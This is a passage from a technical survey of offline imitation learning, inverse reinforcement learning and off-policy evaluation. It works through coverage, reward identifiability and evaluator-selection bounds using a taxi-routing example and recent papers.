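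For a deterministic policy π, the distance is easy to measure because it equals the probability that a demonstrated trip contains at least one action π would not have taken. Suppose 100 of 10,000 held-out trips contain such an action. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence, so if returns lie between 0 and 5, the policy's value is within 0.11 of the demonstrator's. This bounds only the difference between the two values, because the demonstrator's own value remains unknown.

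The same calculation works for a policy that maximizes a reward, but the bound is usually weak. In the 20-junction tree, a demonstrator who takes the best turn 99% of the time completes the best path in 82% of trips. The value of the policy that always follows this path is then within 0.91 of the demonstrator's value. The 70% demonstrator completes the path in only 0.08% of trips, so the bound is almost the full range of 5.

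### Imitation over many steps

A small error at each step can become a large one over a trip. Suppose a copy of the demonstrator picks a different action with average probability ε per step, measured in the demonstrator's states. Over H steps, the probability of at least one difference is at most Hε. If the total reward of a trip lies between 0 and R, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R H ε.

When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that this inequality is tight even in environments with three states. Suppose the correct route earns a reward of 1 per step, but after a mistake the car earns nothing for the rest of the trip. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 0.21 over 20 steps and about 19 over 200 steps, so making the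 trip 10 times as long makes the loss about 90 times as large.

This inequality describes what a given per-step error can cost. It doesn't show how many demonstrations an imitator needs. Consider a class Π of deterministic policies that contains the demonstrator's, and suppose the analyst keeps any candidate that agrees with all n recorded trips. A candidate that differs from the demonstrator somewhere in a share p of trips survives this test with probability (1−p)^n, which is at most e^{−pn}. Adding up these chances over the class shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the chosen candidate has p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and therefore

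J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound depends on the horizon H only through R. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05, 10,000 trips, and 20 steps with a reward of up to 1 per step (so R = 20), the loss is at most 0.034. Bounding the per-step error separately and multiplying by RH would give 0.67.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for much more general policy classes, including neural networks, when the learner chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the horizon when rewards were scaled to remove the effect of length. The result assumes that the class contains the demonstrator's policy and that the learner can use one rule at every step. If the learner has to fit a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with H and the quadratic growth returns.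 Quadratic growth is also unavoidable in general when the demonstrator randomizes and the reward at each step can be as large as 1.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also produce an imitator, by inferring a reward and returning the policy it implies in the original environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves guarantees for this approach with linear rewards. These guarantees require no uniform coverage of states and, in favorable settings, don't depend on the horizon. However, according to *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, no efficient inverse reinforcement learning algorithm avoids compounding errors in the worst case without further assumptions.

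*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that try to match the demonstrator's value without copying every action. This can be easier when several actions are equally good, because the learner doesn't have to predict which one the demonstrator takes. But the learner can end up in different states from the demonstrator. Viano and colleagues prove that an important subclass of these methods can fail offline, even with unlimited demonstrations, if the learner assumes only that its class of value functions includes the demonstrator's. Their algorithm avoids the problem by asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches, which a company with only an old log can't do.

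### Reward error under another policy

The taxi company wants to improve on its drivers, so its policy will differ from theirs. Let J_r(π) be the value of π under the true reward r, and J_r̂(π) its value under the inferred reward r̂. If the transitions are known, the two values differ by the average reward error over the pairs that π visits. The change of distribution used for Bellman errors then gives

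|J_r̂(π) − J_r(π)| ≤ (1/(1−γ)) E_{d^π}[ |r̂ − r| ] ≤ (1/(1−γ)) √( C_π E_D[ (r̂ − r)² ] ),

where E_D is the average over the demonstrations.

Now let π̂ maximize J_r̂ and let π* maximize J_r. As in any search by estimated value, the loss is at most the underestimate for π* plus the overestimate for π̂. Applying the error bound to both gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) ( √C_{π*} + √C_{π̂} ) √( E_D[ (r̂ − r)² ] ).

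The demonstrations have to cover both the policy that is truly best, π*, and the one that looks best under the inferred reward, π̂. If the company only wants to do no worse than its drivers, it can replace π* with the drivers' policy, π_E, whose coefficient is 1, but C_{π̂} remains in the bound.

A very small reward error on the demonstrations can still lead to a large loss. On the two-state road, suppose the main road gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the side street gives none, and the demonstrator turns off with probability 0.0001 at each step. The inferred reward is correct except on the side street, where it is 1. Its mean squared error is then 0.0004. The policy that maximizes it turns off immediately, because the inferred value of turning off is 4 and that of staying is 2.5. The true value of turning off is 0, so the company loses 2.5. If the demonstrator turns off with probability 0.000001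 instead, the mean squared error falls to 0.000004 and the loss is still 2.5.

### What choices reveal about rewards

The company can't compute this bound even if it knows the coefficients, because estimating E_D[(r̂ − r)²] requires values of r, which the demonstrations don't contain. It can only measure how well r̂ predicts the drivers' choices, and relating that to the reward requires an assumption about how drivers choose.

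A common assumption is that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of its action choices. The number λ is called the temperature. Such a demonstrator takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state exactly which rewards are compatible with this behavior. They are the functions

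R_f(s,a) = λ ln π_E(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) | s,a ],

with any function f of the state. Unlimited demonstrations would reveal π_E in the states they reach, but they would not reveal f.

For a policy that stays in those states, this ambiguity matters less than it seems. Adding up the discounted rewards makes the f terms cancel from one step to the next, as in the telescoping identity, and leaves

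J_{R_f}(π) = E[ f(s_0) ] + λ Σ_t γ^t E_π[ ln π_E(a_t|s_t) ].

Changing f shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. For example, when γ = 0.8, setting f = 10 everywhere adds 2 to each reward. This gives a mean squared error of 4 but doesn't change which policy is best. Optimizing r̂ can therefore be harmless despite a large reward error, and it can also do a lot of harm when the error is tiny.

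Under this model, the analyst could compute how much better π is than the demonstrator from λ, the transitions and π_E alone. But the formula depends on ln π_E(a|s) for the states π visits and the actions it takes there, and this is hardest to estimate for rare actions. If an action occurs once in 1,000 visits to a state, its probability could plausibly be between 0.00003 and 0.006. The logarithms of these numbers differ by more than 5, so the analyst's estimate of that action's advantage is uncertain by more than 5λ. If the action never occurs, the data provide no lower limit on its probability.

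For the f terms to cancel, the transitions must also stay the same. If a bridge closes and a turn now leads somewhere else, two rewards that ranked all policies identically on the old road network can rank them differently on the new one. Belomestny and colleagues select one standard reward from the compatible set and bound the error in estimating it. Their bound applies to averages over the demonstrator's own distribution, and the standard reward may differ from the true one.

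### Two features that always move together

A one-step choice shows what remains unknown when a policy takes an option outside the record. Suppose each route has two features, time saved (x₁) and comfort (x₂), and its reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with unknown weights. In every recorded trip, the driver chose between a route with features (1,1) and one with features (2,2). With λ = 1, the driver takes the (2,2) route with probability

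e^{2(w₁+w₂)} / ( e^{w₁+w₂} + e^{2(w₁+w₂)} ),

which depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. If drivers take that route 73% of the time, the sum is 1.

The company then considers a new route with features (3,0).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Route (1,1) | Route (2,2) | New route (3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, no matter how many demonstrations there are. They also agree on every recorded route, so if one of them is the true reward, the others have zero error on the data. But the new route is the best option under the first reward and the worst under the third. Any estimate of its value is therefore off by at least 1.5 under one of those two rewards, by the argument about two indistinguishable environments.

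The data cover the feature direction (1,1) but not (1,−1), and evaluating the new route requires both. If drivers also chose repeatedly between (1,1) and (2,1), that would be enough to fill the gap, because their choices would reveal w₁ and the known sum w₁ + w₂ would then give w₂.

### When an unused option is evidence

The example assumes that the new route did not exist when the drivers made their choices. If it was available and they never took it, that is evidence against the first row of the table. With weights (1,0), a driver choosing among all three routes would take the new one 67% of the time and would have about a 0.00002 chance of never taking it in ten trips. With weights (0,1), the driver would take it 9% of the time and would have a 39% chance of never taking it. Ten trips without the new route are therefore about 22,000 times as likely under weights (0,1) as under (1,0).

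The company can draw this conclusion only if it knows that the driver had the option, knew about it and usually chooses well. If the log doesn't show which routes were open, the company can't tell whether the driver rejected a route or couldn't take it.

Even strong evidence of this kind gives only an upper bound on the value of the unused route. Suppose the driver always chooses the best route and never takes (3,0) when (2,2) is available. Then 3w₁ ≤ 2, so (3,0) is worth at most 2. With non-negative weights, it could be worth anything from 0 to 2. A certificate requires a lower bound, which the route's absence from the record doesn't provide.

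Over several steps, the inference also depends on where the unused action would have led. Suppose a drive lasts five steps, the main road is known to give a reward of 0.5 per step, and the turn itself gives none. The driver is optimal and never turns off. If the turn always leads to the side street, where the car stays, the total reward for turning is 4r, where r is the side street's reward per step. The total for staying on the main road is 2.5, so r is at most 0.625. If the turn leads to a dead end with no reward half of the time, the expected total for turning is only 2r, and r could be as high as 1.25. When rewards are between 0 and 1, this second limit rules out no value of r. The company has no records of the turn, so it doesn't know which limit applies.

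*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) generalizes this problem. It defines the feasible set as all rewards under which the demonstrator's policy achieves the highest possible value from the initial state. To decide whether a reward belongs to the set, an algorithm must compare the demonstrator's actions with the alternatives, which requires the alternatives' transition probabilities. Even unlimited data from only part of the environment don't provide these, so an algorithm can't learn the feasible set offline unless the data cover every state and action.

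They propose learning two other sets that the data do determine. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal whatever the unrecorded transitions are. The outer set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal for at least one possible choice of those transitions. In the road example, the inner set allows r up to 0.625, while the outer set allows every r, because the turn might lead back to the main road. The true feasible set lies between the two.

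### What offline methods guarantee

With finite data, even the inner and outer sets have to be estimated. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, PIRLO, allows for sampling error by shrinking the estimated inner set and enlarging the estimated outer set. With high probability, every reward in its inner set then makes the demonstrator exactly optimal. PIRLO needs more samples than their simpler algorithm, which lacks this guarantee. They also prove a negative result for data that come only from a deterministic demonstrator and so never include the result of any alternative action.

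Membership in the inner set is weak evidence that a reward is the true one. As they note, a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others always makes the demonstrator optimal. A policy that maximizes this reward copies the demonstrator in every state the demonstrator visits. The set also contains the reward that is zero everywhere.

Zhao, Wang and Bai had also used pessimism earlier to give the first guarantees that need only a polynomial number of samples in the standard offline setting. Lazzati and colleagues point out that those guarantees hold under partial coverage only when the policy that collected the data is sufficiently close to the demonstrator's.

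Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, describe the feasible rewards by linear constraints, which makes it easy to search among them. Under a coverage assumption, every reward in their estimated set makes the demonstrator optimal to within order

√( |S||A| / N ),

ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of demonstrated trips. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, a million trips would bring this down to 0.1 if the constant were one.

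Their method sets the reward to zero at pairs the demonstrator never visits, and those pairs add no constraints. As with a Q-learning table that starts at zero, this isn't cautious when rewards can be negative. On the two-state road with a demonstrator who never turns off, a reward of −0.5 on the main road and zero elsewhere satisfies all the constraints, but the policy that maximizes it would turn off immediately. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes coverage. To avoid uninformative solutions such as a reward of zero everywhere, Kim and colleagues suggest picking the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator from a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This selects a more useful reward but adds no information about which reward is true.

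In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) fit a single reward by maximum likelihood. Their method first estimates the transitions from recorded data. It then looks for the reward whose best policy in the estimated environment makes the demonstrated actions most likely, with a penalty on state-action pairs where the estimate is uncertain.

Their main theorem needs data only on the pairs that the demonstrator visits. If these number |Ω| and include |S_E| states, then on the order of

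|Ω| |S_E| ln(|Ω|/δ) / ( (1−γ)² ε² )

transitions, spread sufficiently evenly over these pairs, are enough to find a reward whose log-likelihood is within ε of the best possible. Coverage of the demonstrator is enough because the likelihood concerns only the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's own states. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't limit the error in another policy's value. In the two-feature example, all three rewards have exactly the same likelihood, so each would satisfy the theorem with ε = 0.

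The penalty also affects what the fitted reward means. Because the penalty already discourages unfamiliar actions, the reward doesn't have to account for the demonstrator avoiding them. If the company later optimized this reward without the penalty, nothing in the fit would keep the new policy away from those actions. With the reward and penalty used together, the method did better than earlier offline methods in tests on simulated robots, especially when there were few demonstrations.

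| Method | Coverage required | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the demonstrator's trips | None beyond the demonstrations | Value close to the demonstrator's under every reward |
| Lazzati and colleagues | The demonstrator's own actions | Rewards that certainly, or possibly, make the demonstrator optimal |
| Kim and colleagues (2024) | A coverage assumption on the compared policies | Rewards that make the demonstrator nearly optimal |
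| Zeng and colleagues | Pairs the demonstrator visits | Nearly the highest likelihood of the demonstrated actions |

Only the first row bounds a policy's value under the true reward. The other guarantees describe how the demonstrator looks under the inferred reward.

### Several demonstrators and chosen environments

Demonstrators who behave differently can narrow down the reward, even if none of them is optimal. In the two-feature example, suppose another driver always takes the (3,0) route although (2,2) is available, and the company knows that this driver's choices are never more than 0.5 worse than the best option. Then 3w₁ ≥ 2 − 0.5, so the (3,0) route, which the first group of drivers never took, is worth at least 1.5. This bound comes entirely from the stated limit on the second driver's mistakes.

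Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this idea. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares a number ε_k and keeps only the rewards under which that demonstrator is at most ε_k worse than optimal. The feasible set consists of the rewards that pass this test for all demonstrators, so it can only shrink as more are added. They also give a condition under which it must shrink. If the existing data contain |Z| state-action pairs and the new demonstrator spends a share α of its time elsewhere, it is sufficient that

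ε_new < α / |Z|.

If there are 100 recorded pairs and the demonstrator spends half its time outside them, ε_new must be below 0.005. This threshold is small partly because rewards are scaled to be non-negative and sum to one over all pairs.

Two further theorems describe when every reward in the remaining set makes the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal occupancy. The other doesn't need any demonstrator to be near the optimum, but the demonstrators' limits must together exclude every reward that ranks the optimal policy too low. Under both theorems, a reward that is the same everywhere can remain in the set, so choosing a reward from the set and maximizing it could still produce a bad policy. The declared limits must also be correct. If the second driver's mistakes could lose up to 2 instead of 0.5, the lower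 bound of 1.5 on the new route would fall to 0.

An analyst who can still request demonstrations might instead change the environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose among several sets of transition rules and observe the demonstrator under each. They assume a reward that is linear in known features and a demonstrator with a known temperature. For each environment P, the matrix H_P measures how strongly the demonstrator's behavior responds to changes in the reward weights. If the behavior does not respond to some change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that change.

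In the two-feature example with λ = 1, this matrix is the covariance of the features under the driver's choices:

H_P = 0.197 × [ 1 1 ; 1 1 ].

Raising both weights together changes the driver's behavior, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. The analyst adds up the matrices from all the environments the demonstrator has worked in. For a new environment P, the error of the policy that maximizes the inferred reward is at most proportional to the largest value of

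(uᵀ H_P u) / (uᵀ H_data u)

over the directions u that the available environments can reveal, where H_data is the accumulated sum. This has the same form as feature coverage, but what the data have to cover is changes in preference rather than features of visited states.

Their algorithm first tries each available environment once, then repeatedly picks the one with the largest value of this ratio. After n rounds, the error in any of the available environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithms. In other environments, an additional error can remain that more demonstrations don't remove. In experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. This approach suits a driving simulator or a robotics laboratory, where the environment is easy to change. The taxi company can't rearrange the city, but it could ask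 drivers to choose among routes selected to separate time from comfort.

### Pessimism about the reward

Since the data leave many rewards possible, the company could choose the policy that does best under the least favorable one. A natural score is the worst advantage over the demonstrator,

min over feasible r of [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_E) ],

which compares the two policies under the same reward and so ignores any constant added to both values. If the company assumes that its drivers are optimal, no policy can have a positive score, because every feasible reward makes the drivers at least as good as any alternative. The drivers' own policy scores zero, so pessimism recommends imitation.

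To certify an improvement, the company has to assume that the drivers make mistakes and that it can recognize them. In the two-feature example, drivers take the (2,2) route 73% of the time and the (1,1) route otherwise, for an average reward of 1.73. Always taking (2,2) yields 2, a gain of 0.27 that is the same under all the rewards that fit. But this gain depends on treating the other 27% of trips as mistakes. If the drivers had good reasons that the log doesn't record, such as a passenger asking for a stop, the gain may not exist.

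*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares ways to choose a policy when the feasible rewards conflict. Some methods optimize an arbitrary feasible reward, which works if that reward is correct. Others minimize the worst-case or average loss. These rules give different answers for the new route when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

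| Rule | Choice | Lowest possible value | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize the reward with weights (1,0) | (3,0) | 0 | 2 |
| Maximize the lowest value | (2,2) | 2 | 1 |
| Minimize the largest loss | (3,0) in one-third of trips, otherwise (2,2) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Minimize the average loss, all weights equally likely | (2,2) | 2 | 1 |

The loss is the difference in value between the chosen route and the best route under the true weights. Minimizing the largest loss guards against missing a better route. A company that needs a certificate would prefer to maximize the lowest value, which guards against a bad outcome. Both methods require a limit on the possible weights, because without one the new route could be arbitrarily good or bad.

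The average loss is easier to minimize. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so it is enough to average the feasible rewards and find the best policy for that average. It is harder to decide how to weight the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some demonstrator policies more probable than others before any data arrive. They derive weightings without this bias and a formula for the average reward. As with the Bayesian learner, a low average loss doesn't guarantee the policy's value under the true reward.

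Comparisons can provide the missing evidence when someone can judge options that the demonstrator never took. According to Kim and colleagues in their 2024 work on linear programming, Zhu and colleagues, among others, used pessimism in 2023 to obtain guarantees for policies learned offline from such judgments. The basic idea is to compute a range of rewards that are consistent with the comparisons and to score each policy by the lowest reward in that range. If the reward is linear in features φ with fitted weights ŵ, a lower bound on the advantage of a policy over a reference has the form

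ŵ·(φ_π − φ_ref) − β √( (φ_π − φ_ref)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − φ_ref) ).

Here φ_π and φ_ref are the average features of the two policies, Σ summarizes the feature differences between the compared options, and β sets the confidence level. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The penalty is small if people have compared options that differ in the same way as the policy and the reference do.

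Suppose passengers compare the (3,0) route with the (2,2) route, and their answers follow a logistic curve in the difference between the two rewards. If 6 out of 10 prefer the new route, the estimated advantage is 0.41, but an approximate 95% lower bound is −0.66, so a pessimistic learner keeps the old route. If 60 out of 100 prefer it, the lower bound is 0.07 and the learner switches. More comparisons between (1,1) and (2,2) would not have helped, because they don't measure how passengers trade time against comfort.

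These bounds rely on the assumed curve, and Kim and colleagues warn that such guarantees can fail when people's preferences don't follow it. Their method replaces the curve with linear constraints that require the inferred reward to agree with the recorded comparisons.

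## Can coverage be checked before the policy is used?

An analyst can't compute the concentrability coefficient C_π from the record alone, because the states π visits depend on transitions that the record may not contain. Fitting transition probabilities to the record and simulating π doesn't solve this, because the fitted environment contains only recorded transitions, so the simulated policy can never reach a state outside the record.

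Suppose a taxi log contains ten turns off the main road, and all ten led to the side street. In the fitted environment, a policy that turns off at once stays on the side street forever. But at 95% confidence, the log is also consistent with a turn that leads somewhere else 26% of the time. With γ = 0.8, the policy could then spend 21% of its discounted time in places missing from the log.

Poor coverage is sometimes easy to see, for example when π takes an action that the drivers never took at a recorded junction. Good coverage is harder to establish because it depends on what the log doesn't contain. Analysts therefore check a substitute for C_π that they can compute.

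| Check | Input | Output | Fails silently when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | Importance weights, and so the action probabilities of both policies | Equivalent number of equally weighted records | The policy also goes where the record has nothing to weight |
| Estimated density ratio | Transitions, start states, a class of ratios and a class of test functions | A ratio for each recorded state-action pair | The test functions can't separate missing pairs from recorded ones |
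| Feature-covariance score | Features of recorded pairs and of pairs the policy would visit | How far the policy's features extend beyond the data's | The features omit a difference that affects value |
| Value interval | Transitions with rewards and a class of value functions | Lowest and highest value consistent with the data | The class omits the true value function |

### Effective sample size

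For weights w_1, …, w_n, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same and 1 if a single record has all the weight. Importance weights average one when coverage is complete, so the effective sample size divided by n estimates 1/E[w²], the inverse of the second moment that can replace C_π in the error bound. On the two-state road, the second moment is 20.8 for the policy that turns off at once. For that policy, 10,000 independent records have an effective sample size of about 480.

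A high effective sample size doesn't rule out missing regions. Suppose the drivers always stay on the main road, while the new policy turns off at the first junction on half of its trips. Every recorded trip has a weight of 0.5, so 10,000 trips have an effective sample size of 10,000, the highest possible. The average weight does show the problem, because it is 0.5 instead of 1, but weighted importance sampling removes this sign by dividing by the sum of the weights. Smaller gaps are hard to detect even from the average. If the policy takes unrecorded routes on 1% of its trips, the expected average is 0.99. If the weights have a variance of 1, the average over 10,000 trips has a standard error of about 0.01, which is as large as the shortfall.

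Large weights can also be too rare to appear in the sample. In the queue example, the second moment of the weights is infinite for the policy that keeps the server busy 75% of the time. But 10,000 independent observations of the recorded queue rarely include one with more than about 13 customers, and the effective sample size computed from them is typically a little over 2,000, which looks large enough.

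### How well it predicts errors

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested the effective sample size in a benchmark of six estimators on five datasets. The decisions have one step, in which an organization scores people and treats the highest-scoring share that its budget allows. The organization wants to estimate the value of this rule from data logged under a different rule.

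For such a rule, the weight is 1/q(x) if the logged action matches the rule's action and zero otherwise, where q(x) is the logging policy's probability of that action for person x. The weights average one and their mean square is the average of 1/q(x), so with plenty of data

effective sample size / n → 1 / E[1/q(x)].

If the logging policy chooses the rule's action with probability 0.98 for 60% of people and 0.02 for the rest, this fraction is about 5%. If it tosses a coin for everyone, the fraction is 50%, and if it agrees with the rule 98% of the time for everyone, the fraction is 98%. A nearly deterministic log can be very good or very bad, depending on whether it agrees with the new rule. As Li made the logging policy disagree more with the rule, the median fraction fell from 0.56 to 0.42 and then 0.19, and the failure rate of importance sampling at the most deterministic setting rose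 from 8% to 13% and then 32%.

Li measured how well the check ranks risk using the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The effective sample size had an AUC of 0.85 across logging environments, and 0.83 and 0.91 on two held-out groups of problems. However, it was weak at ranking candidate policies within a single log, which is the comparison a company with one log needs.

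These scores also depend on knowing the logging probabilities. When Li estimated them from the data instead, failures of importance sampling rose from 6.3% of configurations to between 37% and 63%, depending on the probability model. With a poor model, the AUC of the effective sample size fell to about 0.5 and then to 0.05. At 0.05, failures nearly always had a higher effective sample size than successes. For example, if a poor model predicts a probability of 0.5 where the true one is 0.02, a weight of 50 becomes a weight of 2. Doubly robust estimates, which combine weights with an outcome model, hardly changed. For human demonstrators, the analyst always has to estimate the action probabilities, so a healthy effective sample size is weak evidence.

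The benchmark also includes rules that were fitted and evaluated on the same data. Fitting only the outcome model on separate data, a common precaution, made the estimates more optimistic. Fitting the rule itself on separate data reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight settings. This evaluates the learning procedure, averaged over the rules it produces on different parts of the data, rather than the one rule fitted on all the data.

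Li's benchmark, a preprint by one independent researcher, uses simulated logging policies and caps the weights at 50. It doesn't test sequences of decisions, where weights multiply across steps. An older benchmark, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), addressed reinforcement learning. It was created because earlier papers had tested their methods under such different conditions that practitioners could hardly choose among them.

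### Density ratios and features

An analyst can also estimate the density ratio using the occupancy balance condition described earlier, then check its largest value or second moment.

The result depends on the test functions. Suppose the drivers never turn off, while π turns off with probability ½ at each step. If the test functions depend only on the car's position, a ratio of 1 everywhere satisfies every balance condition, since all recorded transitions start and end on the main road. Coverage looks perfect, yet with γ = 0.8 the policy spends two-thirds of its discounted time on the side street. Adding a test function that equals 1 for turning off and 0 for staying would reveal the problem, because the condition would then be off by

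0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, developed a method for choosing among several estimated ratios with held-out transitions. Their theory assumes that the data give positive probability to everything the policy visits, since otherwise the true ratio doesn't exist. The method can thus help an analyst estimate a ratio, but it presupposes the coverage that the analyst wants to check.

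Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends density ratios and ridge leverage scores as stand-ins for coverage, and advises against deployment when they are poor. A leverage score measures how unusual a feature vector φ is compared with the data:

φᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ,

where Σ_D is the average of φφᵀ over the record. The ridge version adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ_D so that the inverse always exists.

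A low score is reassuring only if the features contain everything that affects value. If they describe a street only by its length and number of lanes, a flooded street gets the same score as a dry one. Analysts often compute these scores from the last-layer features of a neural network, but Jiang and Xie point out that this heuristic breaks the theoretical guarantee. The analyst also needs the features of the state-action pairs the policy would visit, but can get these from the record for only one step, by combining recorded states with π's actions.

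A related quantity doesn't require knowing where the policy goes. If the value function is linear, Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ, its coefficients solve Aθ = E_D[φ(s,a) r], where

A = E_D[ φ(s,a) ( φ(s,a) − γ φ(s′,π) )ᵀ ].

The data determine θ if A is invertible, and the estimate is stable if the smallest singular value of A is well above zero. Checking A can detect a failure that the covariance score misses. In the earlier example where a road with feature 0.8 leads to a street with feature 1, the covariance formula gave a reassuring 1.45 although all the data came from the road. For those data, A is the single number 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = 0, so the data don't determine the value.

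However, the smallest singular value is hard to interpret. Jiang and Xie note that rescaling the features changes it, and that a redundant feature makes it zero even if coverage is good. Using it to check coverage also assumes that the value function is linear, which the data can't confirm in unrecorded states.

### The width of a value interval

Coverage matters only where it affects the estimate of the policy's value. A value interval measures this effect directly, because it is the range of values for π given by the candidate functions that fit the data. If the interval is wide, the data are not enough to determine π's value precisely.

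A narrow interval can come from the data or from a restrictive class. Suppose the drivers never turn off, the main road gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the side street gives either 0 or 1. The policy that turns off at once is worth 0 or 4. If the class allows any value between 0 and 4 for turning off, the interval is 0 to 4 however long the log is. Now suppose the class assigns the same value v to both actions on the main road. The recorded transitions then require v = 0.5 + 0.8v, so v = 2.5. The interval shrinks around 2.5 as the log grows, although the true value is 0 or 4.

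The analyst can guard against this by adding functions to the class and seeing whether the interval widens. Intervals built by reweighting Bellman errors need only realizability, so a larger class is safer for them. Even if the interval stays narrow, the analyst may have missed a function that would widen it. If no candidate fits the data, the class is probably wrong, but a class can fit every recorded transition and still be wrong elsewhere.

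When the reward is inferred, the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. In the earlier example, the same new route was worth 3, 1.5 and 0 under three different rewards, and the interval could be very narrow under each of them.

### Hidden causes of the demonstrator's choices

All these checks can pass even when the log omits something that influenced both the drivers' choices and the outcomes. In the earlier example, half of all days are jammed, and drivers turn off on exactly those days. Suppose the side street gets passengers there on time on 40% of jammed days and 90% of clear days. A policy of always turning off would then be on time on 65% of days.

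For a log of 10,000 trips that omits traffic, the effective sample size is about 5,000 and the density ratio is 2. Hoeffding's inequality gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.42 for turning off. The estimate is wrong by 25 percentage points, even though every check looks good. The same log could come from a city where the side street is on time 40% of the time every day and drivers turn off at random half the time. By the two-environment argument, no calculation on the recorded variables can distinguish the two cities.

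Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so treatment can look harmful if the analysis doesn't account for how ill they were. They stress that statistics alone can't establish that a dataset contains every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, so someone who knows how clinicians make decisions has to judge whether it does.

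An analyst can also hide a recorded cause by simplifying the data. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the patient's state and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy was 14%. The patients were the same each time, so at least some of the clusterings must have lost information relevant to treatment.

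Sensitivity analysis can show how much a hidden cause of a given strength would matter, though it can't remove the hidden cause. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) computes a policy's worst-case value when the true transitions may differ from the recorded ones up to a limit Λ. In a sepsis simulator, one estimator's result fell from 0.532 at Λ = 1, which allows no difference, to 0.338 at Λ = 4. Another's rose from 0.386 to 0.534 between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2. A true worst-case value can't rise when the limit is relaxed, so the increase reflects estimation error. The analyst also has to choose Λ from outside knowledge, because the log doesn't show how strong the hidden causes are.

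### Testing the evaluator

Methods that fit a value function have settings, such as the size of a neural network or the number of training rounds. Different settings give different candidate value functions, and the analyst has to decide which is closest to Q^π, whereas in supervised learning the analyst would choose the settings by held-out error.

Jiang and Xie emphasize that the standard methods can't identify the correct function even when there are only two candidates and one is exactly right. Squared one-step error can be lower for the wrong candidate when transitions are random, and correcting for this requires a second class of functions, which must also be chosen well. Using fitted Q evaluation to select among learned policies leaves its own settings untested. Better data don't solve the problem in general, because Foster and colleagues give examples with only two candidate functions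 in which evaluation fails despite a bounded concentrability coefficient.

Progress therefore depends on additional assumptions. van der Laan and colleagues compare each candidate Q_i with each rival Q_j by calculating a held-out average of

( Q_i(s,a) − Q_j(s,a) ) ( Q_i(s,a) − r − γ Q_i(s′,π) ).

The method takes the absolute value of the average one-step error, subtracts a penalty to allow for the possibility that no candidate is exactly right, and chooses the candidate with the smallest maximum score. The one-step errors aren't squared, so the noise from random transitions averages out.

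In the earlier junction example, the squared error was lower for a false candidate that assigned 2.5 to both the fast and the slow street than for the true value function. Without the penalty, the new score is 0.625 for the false candidate and 0 for the true value function, so minimizing it selects the true value function.

To see when this can fail, let e be the error of Q_i and suppose the rival is the true value function. The average is then

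E_D[ e(s,a)² ] − γ E_D[ e(s,a) e(s′,π) ].

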